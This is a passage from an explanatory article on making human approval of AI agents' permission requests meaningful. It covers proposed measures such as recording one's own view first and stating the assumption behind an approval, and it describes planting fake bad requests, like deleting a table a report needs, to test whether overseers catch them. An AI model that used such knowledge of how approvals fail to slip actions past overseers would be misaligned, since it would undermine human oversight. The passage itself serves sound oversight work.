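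Mitchell and colleagues list several measures meant to help an overseer understand what she is approving. She could write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, review a finished batch of related changes, or choose between alternatives instead of answering yes or no. At important moments, the program could ask what assumption her approval rests on. For the deletion, the manager would have to say that nothing else uses the table, which might prompt her to check. These measures take time, and initial evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Mitchell and colleagues based these proposals on earlier research and haven't tested them on permission requests.

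An employer can test whether such a measure works by planting requests it knows are bad, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The company could send the manager a harmless fake request to delete a table that a report needs. If she approves it, the company learns that her approval is not working as a check, and can give her better information or move the decision to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for this purpose, but warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge the overseers' performance.
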